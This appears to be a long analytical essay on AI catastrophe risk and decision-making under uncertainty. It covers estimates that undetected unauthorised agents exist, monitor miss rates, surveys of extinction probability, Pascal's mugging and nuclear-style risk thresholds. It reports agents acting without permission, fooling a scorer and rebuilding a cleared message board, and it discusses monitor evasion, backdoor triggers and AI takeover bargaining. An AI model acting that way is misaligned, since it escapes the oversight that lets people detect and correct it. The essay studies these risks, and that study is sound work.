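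Four of the five delays in the table lasted more than two months, so some AI agent is probably doing something unauthorised that its developer hasn't noticed. It is much less likely that any such activity can no longer be stopped. It helps to estimate these two probabilities separately. If, for illustration, the first is 50% and one in a thousand such cases is unstoppable, the chance that an unstoppable case already exists is 0.05%, a twentieth of the 1% used above. The one in a thousand is a guess, and disagreement about the result is mostly about that figure.

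### Can anyone test for a hidden system?

No search could rule out a hidden system somewhere in the world. But investigators can test narrower claims, such as whether agents have created unauthorised accounts at a particular company.

After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known intrusions again and nothing else as severe. This is moderately good evidence that the search works, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. But the investigators already knew what those four looked like. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, and it might share their blind spots.

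Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox to reach outside systems it wasn't supposed to access.

A better way to estimate m is to plant staged incidents and count how many the monitors miss. Suppose investigators hid 100 realistic examples in a company's records and the monitors found 95. A real incident of the same kind would then have about a 5% chance of escaping notice, and if the monitors found nothing, a 1% prior would fall to about 0.05%. This works only if the planted examples are as hard to find as real incidents. In the test described earlier, Anthropic's monitor missed half of 40 specially designed attacks on every run, so if that monitor alone found nothing, the prior would at best fall by roughly half.

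Outsiders would have more reason to trust the results if someone other than the developer did the checking. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

Some observations should raise the estimate considerably. Examples are a leading company's weights turning up on a stranger's server, or a large block of chips running work that no customer had ordered. Another is agents altering their records to mislead their human overseers, which would go further than the July agents, which were mostly trying to fool a scorer. The estimate should also rise if an AI system in a controlled experiment survived for months while skilled defenders tried to remove it. That would show that known systems could do what the hypothesis requires, even if nobody had found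 one doing it outside the experiment.

The estimate should fall if monitors caught nearly all the planted incidents, if outside investigators with full access searched several companies and found nothing serious, or if governments accounted for most of the chips whose owners are now unknown. Further minor incidents would have a mixed effect, because they would show that agents still act without permission but also that people are finding them.

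A search could offer only brief reassurance. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board in early July, and the agents had built another by 8 July.

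## Should a plan count the scenarios in which nothing can be done?

If a dangerous system is already running and nobody can stop it, no plan a government adopts now will change the outcome, so it seems reasonable to leave that scenario out when choosing between plans. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, supports this, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

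### Why a hopeless case cancels out

The reasoning goes back to the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1954. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quotes Savage's story of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. So he should buy without knowing who will win.

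A closely related rule applies to hopeless scenarios. If two acts have the same result in some state of the world, that state cannot affect which act is better. Another paper called *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) gives Savage's formal version, known as P2. Under P2, replacing the shared result with any other shared result does not change the ranking of the two acts.

Let q be the probability that catastrophe can no longer be prevented. In scenarios where it still can be, suppose plan A lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and plan B, with the same resources, lowers it by 4. Averaged over all scenarios, A lowers the risk by 10 × (1 − q) points and B by 4 × (1 − q). That is 7 points for A and 2.8 for B if q is 30%, or 1 point and 0.4 if q is 90%. A is two and a half times as good as B at any value of q below 1, so someone choosing between them does not need to estimate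 q.

Baccelli and Hartmann note that many theorists regard P2 as the most contentious rule of rational choice under uncertainty. The best-known objection comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them would also rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in what happens in 89% of cases, where both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, so P2 forbids switching from the safer option to the riskier one. These people seem to value certainty, which is lost whenever q is above zero.

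The objection doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because the example has only two outcomes and A always gives the better chance of avoiding catastrophe. It could matter in a choice between a strict halt that gives up most of AI's benefits for near-certain safety and a milder plan that keeps them.

The budget, however, does depend on q. Suppose a government will pay $1 billion for each point of risk removed, and A now costs $6 billion while B costs $1 billion. If q is zero, the net gain is $4 billion from A and $3 billion from B. If q is 30%, A is worth $7 billion and B $2.8 billion, so the net gains are $1 billion and $1.8 billion, and B is the better buy. If q is 50%, A is worth less than it costs.

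The ranking can change because A and B no longer have the same result in lost worlds, where choosing A leaves people $5 billion poorer. That loss matters if they have years left to use the money. If every lost world were going to end tomorrow, the money would be useless there, and q would again have no effect on the comparison.

Danger in later centuries also affects how much to spend. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that pessimism about humanity's survival reduces the value of lowering the risk, although most people would expect the opposite. If every century carries a 20% chance of extinction, people who survive this one can expect about five centuries, counting the present one. If the chance is 1%, they can expect about a hundred. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore gains an average of a twentieth of a century in the first case and a whole century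 in the second. The argument is much weaker if the danger is temporary, since survivors would then have a long and fairly safe future.

### Lost to which plans?

Another plan may still help in worlds where A and B cannot. If A and B both restrict training, neither will help once a dangerous model's weights are on the internet. Suppose plan C is a resilience measure, such as the physical shutoffs for power stations that Gruetzemacher proposed, and that it lowers the risk by 5 percentage points in the worlds where A cannot help and has no effect in the others.

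| Probability q that A cannot help | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 4 points | 0 points |
| 30% | 7 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 67% | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |

C beats A when 5q is greater than 10 × (1 − q), which means q must be greater than two thirds. Adding C makes the best plan depend on q, which didn't matter when the only options were A and B.

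Anyone who calls a scenario hopeless should therefore say which actions they have considered. Otherwise planners can drop the scenario because none of their plans would help in it, and so never look for one that would.

It can make sense to spend some money on C well before q reaches two thirds. The first part of a budget usually achieves more than the last, since people do the easiest and most useful work first. Suppose half the budget would buy 7 of A's 10 points, or 4 of C's 5. Splitting the money equally then lowers the risk by 7 × (1 − q) + 4q points. At a q of 50% this is 5.5 points, compared with 5 for spending everything on A. With these figures, the equal split beats A alone once q passes about 43%, and it beats C alone until q reaches 87.5%. A government that is very unsure about q would have good reason to fund both.

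### Already lost, or lost unless someone acts

People can easily mistake a preventable catastrophe for a hopeless one. *Bringing About the Past* (Dummett, 1964) describes an argument popular in London during the wartime bombing. Either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't. If it is, any precautions will fail, and if it isn't, you don't need them. Going to the shelter is therefore pointless.

Dummett assumed that nobody would want to accept this argument. It resembles Savage's reasoning, because sheltering appears useless in both cases. But whether a bomb kills you depends partly on whether you go to the shelter.

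The philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the story of the businessman to show how Savage's principle fails in such cases. In Pearl's retelling, the election is for mayor, and buying the property would help a candidate who would be a disaster for the city. Suppose the purchase earns the businessman $1 million whoever wins but raises this candidate's chances by 20 percentage points, and the candidate's victory would cost him $10 million. Buying is better whichever candidate wins, but its effect on the election costs him $2 million on average, which is more than the $1 million he earns, so he should not buy.

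Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only where the states are independent of the acts. Pearl considers this stricter than necessary and would exclude only cases where the act causes a state to become more or less likely. For example, the governments in the greatest danger may also prepare the most, so preparation might be more common in scenarios where nothing can be done. That correlation does not undermine the argument as long as the preparations did not cause those scenarios.

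A plan adopted today cannot change whether somebody stole a model's weights last year, so a planner can safely treat "already lost" as a fixed state. The planner can't do the same with "going to end in catastrophe", because the plan may change it. Suppose that of 100 possible worlds, 30 are already lost, 20 will be fine whatever happens, and 50 will be lost unless someone acts. A forecaster who expected nobody to act would put the chance of catastrophe at 80%. Plan A would save 7 of the 50 worlds where catastrophe can still be prevented, which is a tenth of the 70 that are not already lost. A fatalist might overlook those 7 by reasoning that 80 of the worlds are doomed and the other 20 need no help.

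This is a reason to be careful with published probabilities of doom. Two people who both say 80% may disagree widely about how much can be done, since one may think that catastrophe is already unpreventable in nearly all of the scenarios where it happens, and the other in hardly any.

### Playing to your outs

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post, now usually known as "Death with Dignity", suggesting that humanity had almost no chance of surviving AI. He advised people to aim to help humanity die with more dignity, and measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. Readers argued about how much of the post was a joke.

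The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, p / (1 − p), and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Every doubling of the odds adds the same amount to the log odds, so going from a 1 in 10,000 chance to 2 in 10,000 counts as much as going from one in three to one in two. Measuring progress this way may help people keep working when the chances look terrible, and about 13 doublings would turn 1 in 10,000 into nearly even odds. But log odds are a poor guide to spending, because out of 10,000 worlds, the first improvement saves one and the second saves about 1,667.

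Jeffrey Ladish, who later founded Palisade Research, agreed with the strategy but found its name depressing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) takes an alternative name from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an out is a draw that would still let a losing player win. Players who are far behind do better to work out which draws could save them and play for one of those, however unlikely. They are tempted to limit their losses instead, but this almost always fails.

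A card game illustrates the sure-thing argument. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards from the 40 left in her deck. She has a 5% chance of drawing one, and she should make whatever move would let her win if she does. The move may leave her in a worse position after the other 38 draws, but that doesn't matter because she would lose in those cases anyway.

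Ladish did not want people to wait for one lucky event. He thought someone who knows of no outs should start looking for them, perhaps by searching for talented researchers or for policies that would gain time, and should not settle for the nearest thing to an out. He was unsure how many other people would find the phrase helpful.

### Convenient assumptions

In his post, Yudkowsky warned against a way of thinking that can feel like playing to your outs. A person comes across an unwelcome fact, reasons that everyone is doomed if it is true, and plans as if it were false, then does the same with the next one. If the plan ends up depending on five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 3% (0.5⁵).

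Suppose plan D would cut the risk by 60 points, but only if all five assumptions hold. The chance of that is about 0.03, so on average D cuts the risk by 60 × 0.03, or just under 2 points, while A cuts it by 7 if q is 30%. Someone who takes the assumptions for granted would instead compare D's 60 points with A's 10 and choose D. The sure-thing argument justifies ignoring worlds in which every plan fails, but not worlds in which D fails and A would have worked.

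Ladish agreed that this was a danger, but saw nothing wrong with working on one part of a solution that needs several things to go right. Suppose success depends on four independent things, each with a 50% chance of going right. The chance that all four do is 6.25%. If researchers raise one of the four chances to 70%, the total rises to 8.75%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. That may well be worth doing, but researchers would be wrong to count it as a gain of 20 points by forgetting the other three.

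Several readers thought the comparison with cards was misleading, because a Magic player knows what is in her deck but nobody has a list of all the ways humanity might survive AI. One reader noted that an out may just be the next few turns going less badly than expected. A player in that position should usually make sound, ordinary moves and avoid staking everything on one card.

People can also use the idea of outs to excuse reckless acts. Suppose an activist thinks humanity has a 1% chance of survival with ordinary efforts and a 5% chance with some drastic act. If there is a 20% chance that the activist is wrong and ordinary efforts really give humanity a 50% chance, then the average chance with ordinary efforts is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. If the drastic act would wreck those efforts and leave a 5% chance either way, it would more than halve humanity's chance of survival. With these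 numbers, the act makes sense only if the activist is more than about 92% sure that ordinary efforts give just a 1% chance, and people who have convinced themselves that there is no other way rarely check how sure they are.

Ladish replied that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that people drawn to them tend to carry them out badly. Ladish's example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult bungled much of what it tried, but that attack still killed more than a dozen people. I think a critic of Ladish's post had the stronger argument on the arithmetic alone. Doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so the advice could do net harm even if it misled only a few readers.

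Another commenter doubted that the advice would work for a large group. A card player makes every move for her own side, but a hundred people without a shared leader might pick different outs and get in one another's way. Some might try to win an AI company's cooperation, for example, while others campaigned to shut it down.

### Planning around survival

Some people who expect AI to end in disaster make their personal plans mainly for the futures in which it doesn't. This is survival-weighted planning, and it is sensible for many private decisions.

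Suppose an investor holds a share in an AI company as part of her retirement savings. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the company booms and AI then kills everyone, a 20% chance that it booms and everyone survives, and a 40% chance that AI stalls or governments halt it, leaving the share worthless. If the share would be worth $100 in a boom, its average value across all three scenarios is $60. But she can use the money only if she is alive, and the share's average value in the scenarios where she survives is $33, so she should accept an offer of $50 for it.

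The reasoning works because selling one share doesn't affect whether the catastrophe happens. Applying it to prevention would repeat the mistake of the man who refuses to go to the shelter. Plan A's benefit comes from saving worlds that would otherwise be lost, so a planner who considered only the worlds that survive anyway would conclude that prevention is worthless.

### Making a lost future less bad

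All of these calculations treat every catastrophe that can't be stopped as equally bad. If some would be much worse than others, there may be something worth doing even when nobody can prevent the catastrophe.

Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, considers what people should want from a misaligned AI if they fail to stop one from taking power. The AI should at least not be spiteful, in the sense of valuing the frustration of what others want. It might also care slightly about people. An AI with ambitions across the universe would give up almost nothing by leaving humanity the solar system.

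An AI that gains less and less from each extra share of resources would also be easier to bargain with while people still had some chance of resisting it. Suppose it could either fight for everything, with a 60% chance of success, or settle for half. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, fighting is worth 0.6 and settling is worth 0.5, so it fights. If it values them by their square root, fighting is still worth 0.6, but settling is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so it settles.

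Finnveden argues that some traits may be much easier to influence than others, so developers who could shape an AI in this way might still be unable to make it safe. For example, it might be very hard to make an AI willing to accept correction, but developers might make spite less likely by not training the AI only on zero-sum games.

There is a little experimental evidence that training can make a failure milder without preventing it. *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) describes tests on small models with a planted flaw that made them give harmful answers when a secret trigger appeared. Ordinary safety training barely changed this. Training the models to prefer useless answers to harmful ones, without using the trigger, made the triggered answers considerably less harmful. However, these models also refused somewhat less often, and Stastny suspected that almost any unusual training data might disrupt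 such a flaw. A planted flaw in a small model is also very different from the aims of an AI that has taken over, and Stastny was very uncertain which traits people should try to give such an AI.

How much this work is worth depends on a moral judgement. Suppose we score a good future at 100, extinction at 0 and a future full of suffering at −100. A measure that changed the outcome from suffering to extinction in 5% of lost worlds would then be worth as much as one that changed it from extinction to a good future in 5%. The first measure would be worth more than the second to someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering, and nothing to someone who thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome. Forethought considers all such measures much worse than building safe AI.

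The point of no return may come years before the harm, as Kokotajlo argued, and people would still benefit from medicine, schools and clean air in those years. Spending on prevention therefore has a cost even in scenarios where prevention fails, because the money could have gone to these things instead.

Some people might want to leave a record of humanity, whether or not anyone ever reads it. NASA did something similar in 1977, when it put recordings of music and greetings in 55 languages on the two Voyager spacecraft. An archive of science, history and art would cost very little compared with a worldwide halt, and if some people survived after all, they could use it to rebuild.

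## How much weight does a small chance of an irreversible loss deserve?

A government can often choose between two ways of reducing a risk without knowing how likely it is that catastrophe is already unavoidable. But to decide how much to spend, it needs a rough estimate of the preventable risk, and people who have thought hard about AI give estimates from well under 1% to 99.99%. It also needs a policy for very small probabilities, because an irreversible loss might be so bad that even a remote chance of it would seem to justify almost any sacrifice.

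### How small is the chance?

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked roughly half of these researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

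Small changes in wording affected the result. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for every version of the question except one, which asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI and got 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the outcome cannot be more likely to happen that way than to happen at all. Different people answered the two versions, which may explain some of the gap, but people also tend to find an outcome more likely when a question describes how it would happen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected more broadly, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey's framing promotes the idea of an existential threat.

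Researchers have since asked other groups different questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from May and June 2026. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts read one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) questioned national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*.

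| Study | Who answered | What they were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | Median by 2100: 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
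| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Experts from a panel of 272 | Misaligned AI causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | Mean 9% with practical precautions, about 17% without |
| IST, 2026 | 111 national security practitioners | AI beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it | 33% of respondents expect it |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions define a catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is a far lower threshold than extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005, and the United States recovered. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but counted a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's question also counts deaths, so it leaves out a permanent takeover in which few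 people died.

IST's question comes closest to permanent loss of control, but its 33% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If a third of them thought the event 60% likely and the rest 5%, their average estimate would be about 23%. In IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one of the researchers says that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. That claim is much stronger than the 33% figure, unless it includes cases in which people could regain control.

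Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey, among people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard about AI risk. In a 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at about 3%, while superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, put it roughly ten times lower. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

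Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the questions in their panel, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single number from a well-known researcher therefore leaves out the wide range of values that researcher considers plausible.

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe received a lot of attention in September 2026, after Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. Christiano then said there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists other estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist,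 puts the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10% to 20% but says that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that a percentage makes a gut feeling sound like a measurement. The objection is fair, because we can check a weather forecaster who says 10% against hundreds of past forecasts, but nobody has a record of predicting human disempowerment. Asking AI systems does not help either. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' answers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys or experts, so the models are probably repeating what people have written.

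Any estimate of the risk of permanently losing control of AI is a guess, and zero is an extremely confident one. Suppose someone is 95% sure that permanent loss of control is impossible, and thinks the risk is 20% if they are wrong. Their overall estimate is 0.05 × 20%, or 1%. To get down to one in a million with the same 20%, they would have to be 99.9995% sure that it is impossible. Few people who call the danger far-fetched have arguments that could support so much confidence.

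### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a general version of this reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an expert argues that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening, that figure is the probability if the argument is sound. The argument might be wrong, because of a bad theory, a model that leaves something out or a slip in the calculation. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

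P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an expert estimates a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The case where the reasoning is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, some 10,000 times the expert's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Having other people check the argument could change the total a great deal, while lowering the expert's estimate to one in a trillion would hardly affect it.

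One in a thousand is a fair error rate to assume. A 2007 study of 9.4 million biomedical papers estimated that between 10,000 and 100,000 of them, or about 0.1% to 1%, ought to have been retracted. Ord and colleagues also describe Castle Bravo, a 1954 US nuclear test. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because although their arithmetic was correct, they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

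The weak point in the formula is the 1%, because somebody has to choose it. The figure should be the probability one would have given the catastrophe without the argument. If a physicist's proof that a new toaster cannot destroy the world contained an error, the chance of the toaster doing so would still be practically zero, not 1%. The figure is much harder to choose for a machine designed to outperform people at almost everything.

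Doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. Suppose one person considers a pessimistic argument that implies a 95% chance of catastrophe, gives it a 20% chance of being sound, and would otherwise estimate 3%. Their overall estimate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 3%, or about 21%. Another person considers a sceptical argument that implies a one-in-a-million chance, gives it a 90% chance of being sound, and would otherwise estimate 5%. Their overall estimate is about 0.5%. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40, compared with nearly a million for the figures the arguments imply.

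### Expected value and the mugger

The usual way to weigh a small chance of a great loss is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A measure that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, and would be worth an enormous amount of money by ordinary standards.

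The total grows much larger if one counts future people. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or 100 million, lives in expectation. Critics find this suspicious because people could claim that almost any project has a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction.

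Yudkowsky named the difficulty "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to use magic powers to repay him with a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that this is true. Multiplying the two gives an expected 100 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet, so Pascal hands it over. He could reply that bigger promises deserve less belief, but then the probability he assigns would have to fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

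*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows how hard it is to decide how much weight a small chance of an enormous payoff deserves. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a tenth of a percent, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that day.

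Anyone who thinks this person has made a terrible mistake must reject something that looked reasonable. One could refuse one of the swaps, which means turning down an improvement, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. One could accept every swap and call the final ticket the best, which they call recklessness. Or one could hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first. A person with those preferences would pay to go back to the first ticket and start swapping again, so the devil could collect a fee each time round.

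One objection to the paradox is that the value of a life can't keep increasing tenfold with every swap. If value has a ceiling, the swaps eventually stop being worth making. But this view is a form of timidity, and it has the odd result that someone already close to the ceiling would pass up saving a vast number of further lives for a very slight increase in safety.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion, which philosophers usually call fanaticism. Fanaticism is the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some prize so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the certain benefit. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives are worse. For example, someone who rejects fanaticism may find that the right choice today depends on how well people lived in ancient India. The choice cannot affect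 those people, but their welfare changes how much a further benefit adds to the total.

The main objection to fanaticism is that a fanatic would give the mugger everything. A fanatic's decisions may not even be stable. If a one in ten quadrillion chance of a vast reward counts, so does a similar chance that paying the mugger will anger a second magician, who then tortures everyone for longer. Nobody can say which chance is larger, so a fanatic's decisions would depend on comparing guesses that no evidence can improve.

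Other philosophers would ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men did not worry about. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), thinks each person may choose a threshold, and suggests about one in two quadrillion for himself. Someone who adopts a threshold can ignore the mugger if the probability of the mugger's story falls below it. But the two proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and no argument clearly favours any particular threshold between them.

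The more serious objection is that the answer depends on how one divides a risk. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 3.6 million per day. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each day's risk would ignore the danger for the whole century. In reply to a similar proposal by Nicholas Smith, Yoaav Isaacs showed in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) that ignoring small probabilities can lead a person to accept very large risks for almost no reward. A defender of the threshold can add up related risks before applying it, but then needs a rule for which risks are related.

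### Why 1% is an ordinary risk

A 1% risk is far above every threshold described above and raises none of these difficulties. Americans have about a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, and people don't regard wearing a seat belt as giving in to Pascal's mugger. The case for reducing such a risk also doesn't depend on speculation about future generations, because 80 million expected deaths among people alive today are reason enough.

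By contrast, a one in a trillion risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which would hardly justify any effort. The risk becomes important only after one adds Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, which raise the expected loss to 10,000 lives. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on a very large number that nobody can check, as it does with the mugger's offer. Monton's threshold would not exclude a one in a trillion risk, but Buffon's would, so people who reject fanaticism can disagree about whether to ignore it.

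Even the low estimates of AI risk are far above one in a trillion. The 2026 expert panel's smallest median, for a disaster by 2030 if AI progress is slow, was 0.08%, which is above even Buffon's threshold. Anyone who dismisses AI catastrophe as a Pascalian worry therefore needs an argument that the probability is many orders of magnitude lower than these experts think. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula also applies to that argument.

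Very small probabilities do arise when people consider how much difference they can make individually. Suppose 100,000 people, working together for several years, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9%. On average, each of them lowers it by one in 100 million. If they all declined to help because that chance is so small, 8 million more people would die in expectation. Voters and people who get vaccinated are in a similar position. It seems more sensible to judge the joint effort first and then ask whether one's own contribution is worth making. This works only if the joint effort would achieve something. A project with at most a one in 100 million chance of mattering, even if everybody helped, would be much closer to the mugger's offer.

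### Paying extra to keep a choice open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that governments should sometimes spend more to guard against a risk than its expected value would justify. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) sets out two principles. If a harm would be irreversible, officials should be willing to pay a premium to keep their options open while they learn more. If a harm would be catastrophic, they should give special attention to the worst case, even if it is unlikely, and buy something like insurance against it. Sunstein would allow this even if officials cannot reliably estimate the probability of the worst case.

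The argument for giving up some benefit to keep options open comes from economics. Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 20 and a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100 (the units are arbitrary). Going ahead now is worth 18 − 10, or 8, on average, which seems better than abandoning the technology. But suppose a year of research would show whether it is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 17. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 17, or 15.3, on average, because people can cancel the technology if it is harmful.

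The result depends on whether the harm is reversible and whether people learn anything by waiting. If they could undo a mistake and lose only 5 in total, going ahead now would be worth 18 − 0.5, or 17.5, which is more than waiting would be worth. If people learned nothing from the research and went ahead anyway, waiting would be worth only 15.3 − 10, or 5.3. A pause in AI development that produced neither better tests nor better safety methods would resemble this second case.

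Sunstein is also a well-known critic of the strong precautionary principle, which forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe. Precautions can themselves cause serious harm, so a government that applied the principle consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein discusses US Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine". After the attacks of September 2001, Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Treating 1% as 100% gives a threat a hundred times too much weight, and may lead a government into a war that is more dangerous than the threat.

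The same objection applies to halting AI. A halt would give governments surveillance powers that a dictator could abuse, and it might lead them to bomb a rival's data centre and start a nuclear war. A long halt would also delay new medicines and any help advanced AI might give in preventing other disasters. Some of these harms would be catastrophic and some irreversible, so by Sunstein's principles a halt also warrants caution.

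Forecasts give a rough idea of how much a halt's effect on other dangers could matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. That leaves about 5 percentage points for everything else, though medians do not subtract exactly. Suppose a halt lowered the AI risk to 2%, the panel's figure for slow progress. The total would fall to about 7% if the halt did not change the other dangers, but rise to about 17% if the resulting tension and lost technology tripled them.

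A halt to AI development could lead to tyranny, but so could rapid AI progress. The same experts gave roughly a one in four chance that rapid progress would be followed by at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies becoming authoritarian by 2040. A government that rejects a halt because of the surveillance a halt requires should count this risk too. The objection is therefore strongest against a halt that a few countries enforce by threats, and much weaker against measures such as hardening power stations, which would be useful even if the danger from AI is small.

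### How nuclear regulators and physicists draw the line

Nuclear regulators have had to decide which disasters are too unlikely to design against. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation lets designers exclude a fault inside the plant from the main safety design if they expect it to occur less than about once in 100,000 years. For earthquakes and other natural hazards, the threshold is once in 10,000 years. For rarer events, designers must still study the severe accidents that could result and make reasonable improvements.

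The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a stricter figure for dangers from outside the plant, such as an aircraft crash or an explosion at a nearby factory. Designers can generally leave these out if the chance that they will cause a serious release of radiation is below about one in 10 million a year. The commission accepts one in a million if the calculation deliberately overestimates the risk.

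Britain also has targets for accidents that would kill 100 people or more. The limit for each site is one in 100,000 a year, and the objective is one in 10 million. The expert panel put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, which averages about one in 3,700 a year. This is about 27 times the British limit and 2,700 times the objective, for a disaster that would kill more than 800 million people. Many people who work on national security seem to share the intuition behind such targets. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate.

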